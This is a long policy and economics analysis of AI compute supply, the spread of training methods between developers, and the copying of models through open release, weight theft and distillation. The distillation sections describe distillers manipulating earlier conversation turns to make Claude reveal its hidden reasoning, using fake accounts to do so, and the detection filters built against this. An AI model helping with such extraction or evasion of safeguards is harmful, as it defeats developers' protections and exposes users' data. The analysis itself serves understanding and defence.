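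Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that there are now two markets. He said that large clusters with fast networks were still getting more expensive, and that only clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower networks were getting cheaper. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX rents out large clusters. But SpaceX was itself looking for GB300 capacity that was already running, so that it could serve its Grok model there and use its own Colossus 2 data centre for training. There is also some evidence against his claim. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Anthropic has handed back chips and that SpaceX has cut its rents from $15.50 to about $11 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300.

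### What limits supply

Memory, packaging, electricity and money could each hold back the growth of compute. Akimitsu's figures show who supplies memory and packaging, but not whether either is scarce. Long waits for new chips suggest that something in manufacturing is still scarce, but don't show what. Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in November, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). A company has little reason to commit so much to suppliers in advance if it can buy parts whenever it needs them, though the total also includes commitments to customers.

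The evidence for a shortage of electricity, and of finished data centres generally, is more direct. 快科技's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026), another Chinese report, points out that Musk's requirements ruled out many existing GB300s. He wanted racks with power, liquid cooling, fast networking and working software. Many chips sit idle because they lack these, and the report gives the GB300 racks that Amazon bought for $5 billion in 2025 as an example. If chips are idle for lack of finished data centres, making more chips won't immediately produce more usable compute.

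Adding power capacity takes even longer than adding chips. A typical generator waits about five years to connect to the American grid, up from less than two in 2008, and Akimitsu cites estimates that 2,600 gigawatts of projects are in the queue. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. Data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 percent. The Asset reports acute power shortages in Virginia, Frankfurt, London and Dublin, and says some developers lease whole campuses years before they open. A speaker at a forum in Macau in September said that American projects faced serious delays and that demand in Asia was also far above supply (Fortune, 2026).

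Electricity matters here mainly because companies can't get enough of it in the right places. Its price matters much less, because hardware costs far more than power over the life of a data centre. A developer can therefore afford to pay well above the usual rate, but paying more does little to shorten the wait for a grid connection.

Small developers lost out on five-year contracts because they couldn't finance them. Hyperscalers can finance more, but they are also getting closer to their limit. Epoch AI estimated in May that spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world economy. It also estimated that this spending already consumed most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion.

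Different buyers are therefore limited by different inputs. Someone who needs a large cluster immediately is most likely limited by the supply of finished data centres with power. A small company is more likely to run short of credit, and a buyer placing a new chip order has to wait for the factory to make the chips.

### Whether the shortage will last

One reason to think computing power won't stay scarce is that supply is growing quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, up 110 percent from a year earlier, although some of that growth may reflect higher prices. By the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Buyers could already reserve 20,000 GB300s for delivery in February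 2027 and bargain over the price, according to 华尔街见闻.

快科技 reports that SemiAnalysis expects spending on AI chips to fall by 28 percent in 2028, to $758 billion. That implies spending of about $1.05 trillion in 2027. The supply of compute would still grow in 2028, because companies would be adding $758 billion worth of better chips to those they already have. If demand didn't keep up, the price of renting compute could drop a long way, and companies that signed five-year contracts in 2026 would then be paying far more than newcomers.

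Demand may well keep up, however. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple what they use every year, while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, which Epoch thinks would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. In this scenario, the shortage gets worse for everyone else before it gets better, because the two companies take over some of the share of capacity that other users have today.

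One month of lower B300 prices can't show which of these is happening. If the shortage were really ending, rents would fall for large, well-connected clusters, and for older chips at the same time as new ones. Small customers could get one-year contracts without paying much extra, waits for new orders would shorten, and some chips with power and cooling would sit unused because nobody would pay more than the cost of their electricity. At the end of November, short contracts were coming back, but new orders still took months and several older chips were getting more expensive.

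Even a lasting glut of computing power might leave the same companies in control of most of it. The hyperscalers' share rose from 63 to 71 percent in less than two years, during the fastest expansion of supply so far. That share could fall if companies such as SpaceX keep building for outside customers, or if Anthropic and OpenAI buy more of their own chips. But cheap chip rental doesn't by itself make data centres cheap to build, and if rental prices fall far enough, the owners who borrowed the most are likely to sell first.

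## How research knowledge spreads between AI developers

A training method can reach a competitor in a single conversation if someone who knows it is willing to explain it and the listener is able to use it. This is why many writers say that knowledge of AI spreads easily. Getting more chips takes longer, because a company has to wait for a factory to make them and a data centre to power them.

### From o1 to R1 in four months

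In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI said that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results, and that o1 did better the more time it spent reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the procedure, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of the field, describes as on par with o1 at reasoning. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper explaining the method.

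That paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a first version made by applying reinforcement learning directly to an existing model. It reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. A team that read the paper could skip this version, because the paper also describes how the company's researchers trained R1. They first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning, this time also aiming for consistent language. Next they had the model write many answers, kept the good ones and trained it on those, together with material on other skills such as writing. Another round of reinforcement learning made it more helpful and less harmful.

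Four months is probably the low end of how long such a reproduction takes. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it released o1, so the delay since the discovery was longer. DeepSeek was also unusually well prepared. It released V3, the strong base model underneath R1, in December 2024 and must have been working on it before o1 came out. It may have been heading towards the same method anyway. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, which would have let it copy the product without rediscovering the method. Still, OpenAI's secrecy protected its lead for only a few months.

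### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Press coverage of R1 often gave its cost as about $5.6 million. That figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, not the reasoning training that produced R1. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for final refinement. It multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million.

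DeepSeek states that its figure of $5.576 million for the training run excludes its earlier research and its test runs on designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the hardware. The run used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so the figure comes to about $2,700 per chip, a small fraction of the purchase price.

The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 looks right. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the sizes of V3 and its training data, and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek therefore didn't need a secret method to train a model of V3's size with less compute than usual. The reasoning stage can also be cheap. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, put the reinforcement learning for its M1 model at three weeks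 on 512 H800s, or $0.53 million, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

These figures are roughly what it costs to repeat a training run when you already know exactly what to do, but they are a poor guide to what it cost to find out. Even a team with a good recipe has to do some experiments of its own. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model with an openly documented recipe, reports that its developers had to run several experiments to find good reinforcement learning settings for each base model. Another stage needed about 18 hours of computing per round of tests but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

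### Papers, code and job changes

Publication is the fastest channel, because a paper or a piece of open code reaches every developer at once. Its effect is hard to separate from that of other channels, but Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate how much progress developers share overall. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation to their scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning:

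ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, c is its training compute, δ depends on when the developer released the model, ν depends on which developer made it, and ε is the remainder. A tenfold increase in compute raises the left side by 0.79, so a better method that raises it by 0.79 with no extra compute counts as a tenfold gain in efficiency. Between the first and last periods in the data, the efficiency gain shared by all developers was a factor of 7.5. This includes methods that spread through papers, staff or any other route, and perhaps some that several companies discovered separately.

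Staff who change employers take with them both written methods and skills that nobody has written down. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. These figures, reported in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, come from Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. In June, Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models, moved to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic, within a day of each other. When turnover is high, a company that gains knowledge by hiring from competitors also loses knowledge to them. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), a Chinese commentary on researchers' pay.

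Knowledge can spread between developers even before anyone changes jobs. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk's company xAI said that OpenAI typically asks engineering job applicants to present a past project. If this is common practice, developers may learn something even from candidates they never hire.

Researchers also move between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a finding that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China. This makes it more plausible that knowledge moves between the United States and China, but it doesn't show how many of these researchers returned to China or what knowledge they took with them.

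### Suppliers, products and news

Suppliers and investors often deal with several developers at once. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent chips from companies that train competing models. There seems to be no public case of a training method leaking through a shared supplier or investor. In November 2026, OpenAI accused Apple of pressuring suppliers that the two companies share, but Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) describes a dispute about consumer devices. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such leaks don't happen, because a cloud provider that learned from a customer's training runs would be hard to catch.

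A product reveals only part of how its developer made it. Customers can measure a model's abilities, speed and price, but many different training procedures could have produced the same behaviour. Users of o1 could see that it spent time reasoning, which was a useful clue, but they couldn't see which problems OpenAI had trained it on or how the company had scored its attempts.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that researchers have replicated breakthroughs with little information about how they worked. Just knowing that something works is valuable because most research ideas fail. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each costs $10 million to test. A company that tries them in random order will spend $55 million on average by the time it has tested the right one. A competitor that knows only which approach succeeded will spend $10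 million. A developer that wants customers can hardly avoid giving its competitors this kind of help, because advertising a new ability also shows competitors that it is possible.

### What developers keep back

Developers have good reason to publish less, and some evidence suggests they do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models, from training data to usage policies. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Google's and Anthropic's fell by only 6 and 5. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

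Part of the fall in scores may come from stricter marking, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators and raised the standard for several of them. The index also covers much information that would be useless to a competitor. Individual changes in disclosure are easier to interpret. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Developers that release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose how they trained it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, but they averaged only 30 on the index.

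The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, along with a tougher internal review. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company now publishing "the transformer papers". Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. If Google had kept it secret, its competitors might have needed much longer to build their own language models. The six-month embargo is longer than the time DeepSeek needed to match o1.

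The papers that companies publish leave out a lot. In xAI's lawsuit, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* lists what xAI said was in slides that one of its engineers had prepared for OpenAI. The slides allegedly covered xAI's training recipes, which of them had worked best, what caused problems in the later stages of training, and what had gone wrong with xAI's models. A competitor that knew about the failures could avoid paying to repeat them, but a paper about a successful model rarely has room for many of them.

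Mertens and colleagues find large differences between developers in how much performance they get from the same compute. They estimate that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Secret knowledge doesn't explain all of the difference. A company may have better data or may have trained a small model with the help of a stronger one, and either would raise its measured efficiency. Efficiency also varied by a factor of 41 between the more and less efficient models of the same developer, after adjusting for release date. Some of that variation probably comes from models that developers designed for other purposes, but some may mean that developers can't reliably repeat their own best results.

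### What researchers' pay shows

Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to Kabir (2026). OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, Fortune (2026) reports. Bloomberg reported that Meta had agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive, $200 million over several years, while the median research scientist at Meta earned about $400,000, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Meta's chief technology officer rejected the claim, Entrepreneur notes.

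Developers have paid hundreds of times as much for someone who has already trained frontier models as for a talented graduate who could read the same papers and open code. This suggests that the papers and code don't contain everything a developer needs.

Another explanation for high salaries is that chips are expensive and good researchers make better use of them. If a company spends $20 billion a year on compute, a researcher who finds a way to do the same work with 1 percent less saves it $200 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* argues similarly that high salaries are rational for companies that plan to spend tens of billions of dollars. The economist Avi Goldfarb told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that $100 million could be reasonable for a star researcher at a company like Meta, which had made a profit of $62.4 billion the year before.

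This explains why Meta would be willing to pay so much, but such high pay also requires a shortage of people who can use expensive chips well. If thousands of people could save the company $200 million, they would compete for the job and the salary would fall. The electricians who wire a data centre also protect billions of dollars' worth of chips, but nobody offers them $100 million, because many more people can do that work.

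Companies may value those people for their talent as much as their knowledge. Knowing a competitor's secret method is worth less once the method leaks, but good judgment about what to try next remains useful for years. Meta's offers reportedly ran to $300 million over four years (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025)), which seems a long time to pay for knowledge that could leak. The company-wide averages are weaker evidence for either view because they include people who do no research, and because the value of stock awards depends on what investors think the company is worth.

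People with scarce skills also tend to go where the chips are. Mark Zuckerberg has said that having the most compute per researcher helps Meta both do the work and attract the best people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If he is right, a company that lacks chips will also find it harder to acquire the knowledge that might make up for the shortage.

### Restricting ideas by law

In 1977, three researchers at MIT invented RSA, an encryption method that let people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. That July, an employee of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking agency, wrote to warn a professional society for engineers that publishing and exporting encryption research might break the law on arms exports. Scientific American described RSA in its August issue, and MIT offered to mail a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope.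 MIT held the reports back while its lawyers considered the matter, then mailed them. The method appeared in a journal in February 1978. The warning delayed the report, but in the meantime anyone could read about the idea in Scientific American.

American law has had more success restricting information about nuclear weapons. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about their design is classified as soon as someone thinks of it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* cites this as evidence that governments can sometimes restrict information, but questions whether such restrictions last and warns that they could be abused. It suggests considering them for AI only in extremely narrow and dangerous areas. AI knowledge would also be harder to restrict than nuclear weapons knowledge, because thousands of people in private companies use closely related methods for ordinary products.

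Companies mostly rely on trade-secret law, which protects specific information that its owner keeps confidential. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that this law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. An engineer therefore can't legally take a file of training settings to a new employer, but can use the sense of what tends to work that they developed over years of choosing such settings.

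In California, where many of the leading developers are based, employers generally can't enforce non-compete clauses, which would stop staff from joining a competitor. Courts there also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a company sue when a former employee's new job will almost certainly lead them to use its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that one California court saw this doctrine as, in effect, a non-compete clause. London-based Google DeepMind has used non-compete clauses that keep some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year (TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025)). By then, much of what they know about particular methods may be out of date, but their skills will still be useful.

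xAI's case shows how little protection a company may get in California. Eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and xAI alleged that two of them had taken source code. One, Xuechen Li, had given OpenAI a presentation about his work while it was recruiting him. Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says it never acquired any xAI secrets. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good. Asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring, she wrote, and xAI had given no facts showing that OpenAI knew or should have known it was hearing trade secrets. Even if it had known, passively receiving a secret would not have been enough to make it liable.

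A court temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer had its confidential material, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. This weakened xAI's case against OpenAI, because OpenAI is very unlikely to have used xAI's secrets through someone who never worked there.

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used its methods. Beck Reed Riden compares this with a 2019 case about self-driving cars. In that case, an expert testified that a start-up could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks after an employee left its competitor, and the court accepted this as evidence of theft. The same argument would be harder to make about language models, because developers release new capabilities all the time and sometimes catch up with each other quickly without stealing anything.

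### What spreads in months and what takes longer

The broad idea behind a successful method can reach competitors within months, even if its inventor tries to keep it secret. Once somebody publishes a working recipe, another well-equipped team can use it almost immediately. Exact data mixtures, reliable settings, records of failed experiments and the ability to keep a large training run going seem to spread more slowly. Competitors have to hire people who know these things or use compute to work them out themselves.

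It is unclear how much more slowly this knowledge spreads. The efficiency gaps that Mertens and colleagues found are averages over two and a half years, so they could reflect a few advantages that lasted the whole time or a series of short ones. The well-known cases probably also make AI knowledge look easier to copy than it is, because methods that competitors reproduce get more publicity than methods that stay secret.

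*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how AI systems built on small budgets could gradually approach the best ones. The paper acknowledges that leading companies could slow this by keeping their advances secret, but in its model, weaker developers still catch up eventually as long as the industry continues to share some progress. The delay may matter more than the eventual outcome to someone deciding this year whether to buy chips or restrict their export.

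## Trained models are costly to make and cheap to copy

The argument that whoever controls compute controls AI is weakest for trained models. Training takes months of scarce chip time, but it produces a file of weights that can spread as easily as a published method. A company with an enormous number of chips may therefore still lose control of the models it trains on them.

Others can copy a trained model if the developer publishes its weights or if they steal them. A competitor can also distil the model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers.

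### Open release

A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model, cut off a user or patch the copies other people have downloaded. This matters more as open-weight models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

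Giving models away can be profitable for a company that sells the chips needed to run them. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Nvidia benefits because wider use of open models increases demand for its chips. Beam has 501 billion weights, which fill 501 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running a single copy of Beam takes at least seven of them.

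### Theft

A thief who copies the weights gets the exact model the developer trained, while an imitator gets only an approximation. Copying a file the size of Beam takes a little more than an hour over a one-gigabit connection. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a thousandth of that speed, copying takes more than six weeks, which gives security staff far longer to notice the theft.

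Developers have tightened their security as models have become more capable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter safety standard than before, although it hadn't established that the model required it. Anthropic said the standard included security measures to protect the weights from non-state attackers. A national intelligence agency would be a much stronger opponent. A developer that rents its chips also depends on its cloud providers' security.

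There is little public evidence about how often people steal weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, but those secrets may not have included weights. Thieves and victims both have little reason to announce a successful theft, so the shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that theft is rare. Most of the public evidence from 2026 is about distillation.

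### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer starts with a weaker model, called the student. The developer sends questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and keeps the best answers. It then trains the student in the ordinary way, except that the student learns to predict the words in the teacher's answers.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a small example. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They could then reuse the examples without going back to OpenAI.

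A teacher model can grade answers as well as write them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, which provides the scores a developer needs for reinforcement learning. Distillers also use strong models to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

How much a student model learns depends partly on how much of the teacher model's work it sees. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 percent of the problems. One trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 percent, which means it failed about 44 percent more often. The full reasoning contains the steps that led to the final answer,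 including mistakes and their corrections.

Distillation transfers mainly the skills the distiller asked about, and AsiaOne notes that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities. It also tends to leave out the original model's safeguards, because a company collecting examples of good code has no particular reason to collect examples of Claude refusing to help with a weapon. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could become dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

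A distiller still needs plenty of compute. The student model must already be competent before distillation, and training a base model the size of DeepSeek-V3 took about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. The distiller then needs chips to train the student on the new examples, usually to run reinforcement learning, and to serve users. It avoids only part of the cost of discovering and teaching the skills it copies. The teacher's answers are produced on chips that belong to the teacher's developer or its cloud provider, and the distiller pays for their use by the query.

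Training figures give a rough idea of how much compute a follower can save. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or one-eleventh as much, and scored almost as well on Epoch's overall capability index. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and the comparison doesn't show how much of Moonshot's gain came from distillation and how much from better methods.

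### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that ran networks of fake accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

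By September, the alleged scale was much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At an assumed ten cents per exchange, these would have cost about $15 million, very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on the replies. Some conversations contained sensitive information from individuals and large companies.

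Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic holds most of it, and outsiders can't easily check it. The evidence also shows how many answers a company collected, but not how much they improved its models.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies acknowledged that distillation can be legitimate and said that China's leaders tacitly encourage the campaigns but don't direct them.

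Reuters reached a partly similar conclusion from different evidence. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the training material. In the government documents, the state encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, especially for manufacturers, but doesn't tell companies to distil American models. The reviewed material is good evidence that distillation is common, because it comes from Chinese organisations themselves. It is weaker evidence that distillation explains the quality of China's best models, since many of the projects described involved training small models for particular purposes.

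People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Fedasiuk (2026) largely agrees with them in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, arguing that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

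The argument became more heated after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, in July. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers responded that he had provided no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

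Fable 5 probably did not contribute most of K3's ability, because Anthropic released it only about five weeks before K3 came out, and a government order kept it off the market for half that time. Moonshot could still have used it in the last stages of training, and MiniMax's 24-hour switch suggests that distillers can move quickly enough. The September advisory alleges that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, so Fable 5 may have been a small part of a longer effort.

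### China's reply and the accusers' interests

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports these statements and adds that American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models. When American officials raised the issue privately in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials took a slightly softer position, saying they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but making no concrete commitments.

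The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary practice. Anthropic itself says that leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But the main accusation concerns fake accounts, stolen payment details and broken terms of service, and none of these is excused because the technique is common.

The companies making the accusations have a lot to gain from restrictions. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter controls on selling chips to China. It argues that rapid Chinese progress depends partly on distilling American models and so doesn't show that the controls have failed. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the United States was six to nine months ahead and could have been 12 to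 18 months ahead without distillation. If those estimates are right, distillation cut the lead in half, but nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved without it. American developers also face lawsuits from writers and artists who say the companies trained on their work without permission.

### Technical defences

In October, Anthropic described new safeguards for the reasoning that Claude produces before it answers, which is the material distillers want most. Anthropic encrypts this reasoning, but some distillers had found ways to make the model reveal it by altering earlier parts of a conversation. On several newer models, accounts created since 31 August can no longer make such changes while keeping the earlier reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction applies to every account that uses the API.

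Anthropic also uses an automated filter to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and it has banned tens of thousands of accounts. It sets stricter usage limits for repeat offenders and charges for requests that the filter blocks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that these measures reduced the amount of data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent.

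This would be a large improvement, but the figure probably overstates the protection. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the figure refers to reasoning tokens, the pieces of words in which the model writes out its thinking. Distillers can still collect answers and summaries, and a student model trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent in Anthropic's own test. Anthropic also cannot count extraction that it fails to detect. In July, Chhabra spoke of closing accounts that facilitate distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week", far more than the tens of thousands of bans reported in October, so the two figures probably count different things.

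The safeguards also burden honest customers. Some have to rewrite software that edits old conversations for legitimate purposes, such as shortening them. The filter wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, but a customer who sends a million legitimate requests could have several hundred blocked and still pay for them. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic, since distillers are paying customers. It wants other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

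### The proposed American law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would give the government more ways to punish distillers abroad. As introduced in April, the bill would have the State Department identify and publicly name foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. Officials would then decide whether to put later offenders on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The president could also freeze their assets in the United States. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0.

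The bill's definition covers anyone who, without permission, extracts a model's capabilities to build or improve another model, whether by getting around access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms of service that prohibit this. Officials could infer the purpose from the number, pattern and timing of the queries. Training that the model's owner permits is exempt.

This definition gives developers considerable power, because their own contracts would help decide which foreign companies face sanctions. A French start-up that used a few thousand of Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms could meet the definition. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants narrower provisions that don't discourage legitimate research. Fedasiuk would punish large-scale fraud but not distillation itself. He argues that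 a ban would be unenforceable, since any customer can turn answers into training data, and that making models impossible to distil would protect two or three leading companies to everyone else's disadvantage.

LawAI questions the assumption that distillation is "theft". Someone who takes a weights file has copied the developer's property directly, whereas a distiller has usually paid for the answers it trains on, though sometimes with a stolen card. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, according to AsiaOne, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. Zhou reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

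### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They give many models the same tests and combine each model's results into a single score. For each new open-weight model, they look up when a closed model first reached that score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis as the score. In June 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier.

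On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Epoch's range of uncertainty is 148 to 159 for K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro. Because these ranges overlap, averages over many releases are more informative than a single pair of models.

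*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives Epoch's estimate of the average gap as four months, up from its estimate of three months the previous October. Later estimates of the gap for particular skills are longer.

| What the tests measure | Date of estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
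| General capability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General capability, Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more accurate. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, finds open models less robust than closed ones and very far behind on a few unusual tests, though closer overall than many people expected.

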